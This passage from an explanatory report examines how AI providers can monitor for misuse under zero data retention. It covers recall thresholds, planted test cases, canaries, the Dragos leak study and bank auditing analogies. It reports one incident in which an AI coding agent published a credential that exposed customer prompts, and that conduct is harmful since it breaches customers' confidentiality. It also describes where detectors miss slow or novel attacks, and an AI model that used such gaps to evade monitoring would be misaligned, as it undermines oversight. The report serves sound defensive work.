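0.98 × (1 − x) > 0.30, or x < 69%

The strict rule would catch more misuse than the exemption unless more than two thirds of the traffic left. If the customers went to a competitor that offered zero data retention and caught 30 percent of misuse, the strict rule would still catch more than the exemption even if nearly all of them left. Anthropic would lose the revenue, which is how it described the risk in August.

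The calculation treats every customer's departure as equally dangerous, which probably favours the exemption. An attacker can download an open model whether or not a bank uses one. If the bank leaves, its employees lose access to the provider's more capable model, and a thief has one fewer valuable login to steal. But the bank also loses outside monitoring for stolen logins and agents that exceed their instructions.

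The argument would be stronger if open models were as capable as Fable, because customers would then lose very little by leaving and the provider would have less power to insist on monitoring. For now, companies that most want the strongest model have good reason to accept some conditions. Anthropic's work with over 100 of them shows that many preferred a better monitoring system to leaving.

### Ways to close the gap

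A minimum level of monitoring for every account would help most, and much of it is compatible with ordinary zero data retention (ZDR). Per-request screening, monthly flag counts and codes for end users cost little and don't require the provider to store prompts.

However, equal rules do not produce equal detection. A flag count will miss Houze's patient attacker if none of the questions raises a flag, while a monitor that can read both conversations might notice the connection. The provider should therefore set a minimum detection level for each tier, such as 80 percent recall, as well as a list of required safeguards. If ordinary ZDR cannot reach that level for a particular model, the provider has grounds to withhold the model.

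Anthropic's June rule let a customer have ZDR or Fable, but not both. Under such a rule, a provider that can't monitor a customer well withholds only its more capable model, and the customer still has a useful one. The rule protects less as the less capable models improve, so a provider would have to regularly reconsider which models it considers safe to offer with weaker monitoring.

A provider can also restrict only some of a model's capabilities. In September, Anthropic could have let exempt customers use Fable 5.1 for documents and ordinary programming, but limited vulnerability research to workspaces with 30-day retention until EFS was ready. A bank's lawyers would have kept their confidentiality, and only its security testers, a much smaller group, would have had their conversations retained. Some testers would have objected, since a list of a bank's unpatched flaws is among its most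 sensitive documents. They could have waited for EFS or continued with an earlier model.

Temporary exemptions also need a fixed end date. Suppose the weak tier in the earlier example has 10 percent of total traffic, and customers with 4 percent of total traffic move to customer-held records, where recall is 90 percent. Average recall rises from 91.2 to 93.6 percent, but an attacker who finds one of the remaining exempt accounts still faces only 30 percent recall. The last customers to move may be the ones with the most complicated systems and the strongest bargaining position, so without a deadline the transition could last for years.

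Providers should publish coverage figures so that outsiders can see whether protection is equal across customer tiers. For each of its most capable models, a provider could report the share of traffic with checks across requests and the number of organisations with an exemption. It should also report the lowest recall of any tier next to the average. The public learned from a criminal case that TD Bank had left 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years.

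Attackers could learn a little from the published figures about where monitoring is weak, but they can already read in the companies' documentation that ordinary ZDR leaves no conversation to search. A customer might also object if competitors could use a figure to guess how much it uses a model. A provider could avoid that by reporting only totals, rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

None of these measures removes the competitive problem. If Anthropic alone requires monitoring, some customers will move to OpenAI, and OpenAI fears the reverse. Each may prefer that both monitor properly, but neither wants to go first. In the autumn of 2026 they reached similar designs anyway, because customers wanted privacy and both companies wanted to see patterns across requests. That is encouraging, but either company could still win a large contract by offering one more exemption.

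A common legal minimum would remove much of that temptation. It would also pose less antitrust risk than a private agreement on customer terms. Lawmakers could require checks across requests for models above a set capability level, and let each company use its own logs, customer-held records or any other method that reaches the same recall. A small provider could then share or buy a system instead of building one. The requirement would have to cover cloud companies as well, or customers could buy the same model from them with weaker monitoring.

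Such a law would also face the objection from *Rosenow* that a provider searching on the government's orders may be acting for the government. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by instead forbidding companies to sell their most capable models without adequate monitoring, while leaving them free to sell less capable ones under ordinary ZDR. A court might still see this as a mandated search, since a provider couldn't sell its best model without monitoring.

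## Testing that detection works and that deletion happens

A minimum recall is only useful if someone can measure recall. A provider that stores conversations can have people read a random sample and count what the detector missed, but under ZDR nobody can do that. Deletion is also hard for customers to verify, because a company cannot easily prove that it no longer has their data. Testers can partly check both detection and deletion by planting their own material.

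### Planted test cases

The tester opens an account on real ZDR terms and sends requests that should raise an alert. Because the tester wrote the prompts and can keep the responses, they can compare the alert with the full text without using any customer's conversation.

The simplest way to test detection is to send a marker that the detector is designed to flag. Antivirus companies have long used the EICAR file, a harmless string of 68 characters that their products treat as a virus by agreement. An AI provider could train its classifiers to flag a similar phrase. If a tester sends the phrase and a reviewer receives an alert, the connections from request to detector and from detector to reviewer are working.

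A marker doesn't test how well the detector tells dangerous conversations from harmless ones, so the tester also needs realistic cases. Specialists could write a conversation that resembles help with a pathogen but alter the technical details so that the test would be useless to anyone who stole it. To test cross-request monitoring, they would have to write a whole project and spread it over several weeks and sessions.

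The test account has to look ordinary. If weapons questions come within an hour of its creation, the detector may flag it for the wrong reason. Reviewers shouldn't know which alerts are tests, because their work is being tested too. A test is most informative when it runs in a real customer's account, with the customer's consent. At the gene-therapy firm, a security officer could send 40 suspicious requests from an employee's login, where they would mix with the 3,000 flags that the firm's honest work produces each month. Catching the same 40 requests in an empty test account would prove much less, because they would stand out.

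### What 60 clean tests prove

Suppose the detector misses a share p of cases like those in the test. The chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a detector catches the attack in all 60 tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 5 percent. One miss among the 60 raises the bound to nearly 8 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 300 tests without a miss, and 0.1 percent takes 3,000. If each test is a simulated project that runs for a month, 300 of them is a large undertaking, so a provider that claims 99 percent recall for slow attacks should have to show how it arrived at the figure.

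The formula also holds only if the tests are independent. Sixty rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 60. If the testers wrote ten scenarios and six versions of each, the effective sample size may be closer to ten, which would make the bound about 26 percent.

A disconnected detector is much easier to find than one that makes classification errors. A provider with three products, four regions and five models has 60 combinations, and a software update could disconnect any of them from the detector. The detector would then miss everything from that combination, so sending a single test marker through each one every day would expose the fault.

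The provider already has counts of the requests it billed and the requests its classifiers scored, and it should also compare them for each product, region and customer tier. The comparison can reveal routes the testers forgot. If the provider billed 4 million requests and scored 3.96 million, the unscored 1 percent might be random failures or all the traffic from an interface launched last week.

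### Synthetic conversations and volunteered logs

Planted tests are too few to tune a detector, so engineers also need large collections of examples. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a Microsoft team built without using customers' conversations. The team studied psychological harm, not weapons. Their detectors look for eight kinds of behaviour by a chatbot, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting itself as better than human company.

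The researchers wrote a definition of each behaviour, and software turned the definitions into test prompts. Commercial models answered the prompts, and a language model labelled the 47,062 responses. One person then checked 644 selected responses and agreed with the label on 92.4 percent of them. In the best detector, a classifier that needs little compute picked out candidates and a language model then checked them, much like the two-stage filters for weapons.

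The table compares the low-compute classifier alone with the two-stage detector, first on synthetic responses held back for testing, then on two collections of real conversations.

| Test data | Precision, cheap classifier | Precision, two-stage detector | Recall, two-stage detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back synthetic responses | 76% | 86% | 76% |
| Conversations involving delusions | 66% | 97% | Unknown |
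| Conversations with a companion app | 38% | 76% | Unknown |

Recall is unknown for the real conversations because people checked only the responses a detector flagged. To find the misses, someone would have to read a large sample of unflagged responses, which ZDR rules out for customers' traffic. The cheap classifier's precision on the companion app was half its precision on synthetic data. Part of that drop may reflect differences in how common each behaviour was, and the estimate rests on only 100 checked flags. The app's users also did a lot of role-play, which the researchers had left out of the synthetic data, and the detectors disagreed widely about it.

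Akpinar and colleagues recommend using synthetic and outside data to validate a detector without having people routinely read live conversations. They propose this briefly at the end of the paper and did not try it on a running service. They also warn that calibration may not carry over to live traffic. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the cases it scores at 90 percent are real. A provider that sets its alert threshold on synthetic data could therefore get far more or far fewer alerts than it planned for.

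Volunteered logs would show how the detector behaves on a bank's documents and code. The bank could turn on retention for one workspace, or run the provider's test software in its own cloud and return only the totals. To measure misses as well as false alarms, testers could insert synthetic attacks into the volunteered traffic and check whether the detector flags them.

### Methods nobody has thought of

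All these tests draw on methods that the testers know. Suppose 80 percent of attackers use known methods, which the detector misses 5 percent of the time, and the rest use a new one, which it misses 80 percent of the time. The true miss rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%

More tests of the known methods would narrow the estimate of the 5 percent and leave the other 16 points untouched.

A provider can roughly estimate how well its detector handles unfamiliar attacks by keeping old versions and testing them on newer attacks. For example, it can run June's version against jailbreaks that researchers first reported in July. It can also pay outsiders to invent new attacks. Neither method gives a true bound, because people keep some attacks secret, and the ones they disclose are not a random sample.

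### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

A software fault at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia kept a working detector from receiving most of the transactions from one channel. Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. In May 2012 the bank began installing machines that accepted cash and credited it to an account immediately. That November it introduced a new transaction code for some of the machines' deposits, and nobody configured the reporting software to look for it.

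According to AUSTRAC, which sued in August 2017, the bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time between November 2012 and September 2015. The deposits in those reports totaled about A$625 million. The missing reports covered about 95 percent of the machines' reportable deposits. The bank discovered the fault in 2015 and filed the reports within weeks. It also admitted that its transaction monitoring had not worked as intended on 778,370 accounts for some or all of a three-year period. In June 2018 the Federal Court approved a penalty of A$700 million, then the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history. The penalty covered all the breaches the bank admitted, including late reports of suspicious customers.

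In its defence, the bank pointed out that the missing reports equalled only about 2.3 percent of the cash reports it filed in those years. That small share also helps explain why the fault lasted so long. A dip that size in the bank's total would not have worried anyone monitoring it, but a separate count for the machines would have shown nearly all their reports disappearing.

Each channel therefore needs its own alarm for when a detector stops reporting. The alarm also has to go off when reports drop sharply, because about 5 percent of the machines' reports kept arriving.

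Such an alarm can work faster on channels that normally produce more flags. If a region averages λ flags in a period, the chance of getting none by luck is e^(−λ). A region that averages eight weak flags an hour has a 0.03 percent chance of a silent hour, so one silent hour justifies calling an engineer. Severe alerts are too rare for this. If a region averages one a month, it has a 5 percent chance of going three months without one. The provider should therefore set the alarm on weak flags and on the count of requests scored, and use daily markers for quiet channels.

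### The Dragos study

Customers can also plant material in their prompts. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends this in its *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection* for firms that send confidential data to an outside model. The planted item, called a canary, is something nobody has an honest reason to use, such as the password to an empty account, so any use of it shows that someone has read the prompt.

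Dragos, an industrial security company, sent nearly two million prompts containing bait to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The bait included keys to Amazon's cloud, host names, web links and passwords that existed nowhere else (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). Each secret went into only one request, so any use of it showed which route had leaked it. The team traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*). Moore (2026), whose team ran the test, summarises the result in *Three breaches, endless leaks* as three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings.

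| Kind of company | What the researchers found | Were ZDR requests affected? |
|---|---|---|
| Three hosting providers | Intruders were copying prompts | Yes, at two or more |
| Resellers on a marketplace | Sellers could log prompts, and some tried the planted logins | Not reported |
| A Chinese AI lab | Its systems opened planted links from over half the prompts | Yes, about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection" |
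| Large US providers | Some opened planted links after a request | Not reported |

In *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, Constantin (2026) recounts that none of the three hosting providers knew of its breach until Dragos called. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, intruders took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, and those requests contained a couple of hundred cloud keys. The intruders tested some keys within hours, and the stolen keys were eventually used to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems.

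The marketplace leaks didn't require a break-in, because each request goes to whichever seller offers the lowest price, and that seller can turn on logging. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the sellers that Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. Several hundred of the 2,000 routes ran through a system that nobody could identify. A customer who sets a privacy option with the first company in such a chain has no contract with the others.

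Dragos did not name the Chinese lab. MiniMax, one of the companies in the Claude copying case, published a notice on November 24 about similar behaviour in its own systems. It said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked ZDR. It has since switched the mechanism off on the routes it identified and deleted the stored links. It found no sign that other parts of the prompts had reached outsiders. The monitoring was meant to protect the service, but it kept customer content, because a link copied from a prompt is part of the prompt and may open a private document. A provider that builds misuse detection for ZDR traffic could make the same mistake.

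OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, acted on the findings within days. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's connection for one model. OpenRouter plans to run its own canary tests continually and to require validation before it restores an endpoint's status.

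### What a canary can and cannot show

The use of a canary proves that someone read the prompt, but not that the provider stored it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got into one of its servers in November and could have watched requests as the server processed them, even in its confidential mode. Deleting every prompt afterwards would not have prevented this. The timing of a canary's use is better evidence of storage. According to McDaniel, some automated systems opened Dragos's links two or three days after the request, so someone had kept the links until then.

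An unused canary is much weaker evidence, because a provider could store every prompt for years without anyone trying the bait. The 3/n rule is also misleading here because it assumes a steady leak rate. Two million prompts over 2,000 routes is an average of 1,000 per route, and 1,000 clean prompts would suggest a leak rate below 0.3 percent. But the worst breach took everything for a few short periods and perhaps nothing in between, so a route could pass 1,000 tests one day and leak every prompt the next.

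To test deletion, an auditor needs access to the provider's storage. The auditor could send a harmless ZDR request containing a unique phrase, wait until temporary data should have expired, and then search for the phrase in logs, backups, crash reports and training data. To test detection as well, the auditor should send a second request containing something the classifiers flag. Anthropic may keep the flagged text, but OpenAI should keep only the classifier score.

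The search has to include places that people don't think of as logs. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) disclosed a leak of some customers' prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had collected these samples for software testing and stored them in a private repository on another company's site. An AI coding agent then published a credential that opened the repository. The stolen samples included five planted decoys. It is unclear whether any of the prompts came from ZDR customers, but an auditor who searched only the official logs would have missed all the samples.

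Even a thorough search covers only the systems the auditor knows about. Remote attestation would add evidence about which program handled the text, but not about copies made before the text reached that program.

### Independent testers and reviews of the past

US banks must have their AML programmes independently tested by people who don't run the monitoring, either internal auditors or an outside firm. The testers report to the board or one of its committees. The rules set no interval, but the examiners' manual gives every 12 to 18 months as an example. Testers commonly take a sample of transactions from the bank's main ledger and check whether each one reached the monitoring software. That test would have exposed the fault at Commonwealth Bank if the sample had included enough machine deposits.

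Testers also examine activity just below the alert threshold to check whether it is set correctly. An AI auditor could list the accounts that collected 11 flags when the threshold was 12, but under ZDR it would have no conversations from those accounts to read.

After a serious failure, a bank may have to accept an outside monitor for several years. These monitors usually come from a settlement with prosecutors or regulators, although people often call them court-appointed. HSBC's 2012 settlement required a monitor for five years. TD Bank accepted one for three years under its plea agreement and for four under its settlement with FinCEN. An AI provider could have a similar monitor, because most of the job is examining procedures, staffing and test results.

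Regulators may also order a lookback, in which the bank reviews old transactions with a corrected system and files the reports it should have filed. FinCEN required one from TD. Commonwealth Bank could file its 53,506 missing reports only because it still had a record of every deposit.

A ZDR provider can do a small part of this. If it discovers in June that it set the alert threshold too high in March, it can apply the right threshold to the flag counts it kept. If the classifier was faulty, the counts are wrong and the text needed to correct them is gone. Customer-held records would help for as long as customers keep them. Commonwealth Bank's fault lasted about 34 months, so a 30-day window would have covered roughly 3 percent of the missing reports.

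Frequent testing matters more for an AI provider than for a bank. A bank that tests once a year can still repair that year's failures afterwards. Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), an AI provider can't recover what passed through a broken detector between tests. Testing with a daily marker limits that loss to about a day.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks but do not require such audits.

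The audits will probably cover ZDR traffic only indirectly, because these auditors normally check whether a company does what its safety framework promises. If a developer's framework promises to screen every request for weapons help, the auditor can ask for proof that the screening includes ZDR accounts. Planted tests and counts by route would provide that proof without exposing a customer's text. If the framework does not mention ZDR, a developer might pass without anyone examining those accounts. Developers write their own frameworks, so they have some influence over how demanding the audit will be.

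Deletion is further from the law's purpose, since a broken privacy promise is not in itself a catastrophic risk. Most of the companies in the Dragos study would also fall outside the law, so their customers will have to keep planting canaries. Neither a firm that hosts other companies' models nor a reseller working from a home connection is likely to count as a large frontier developer.
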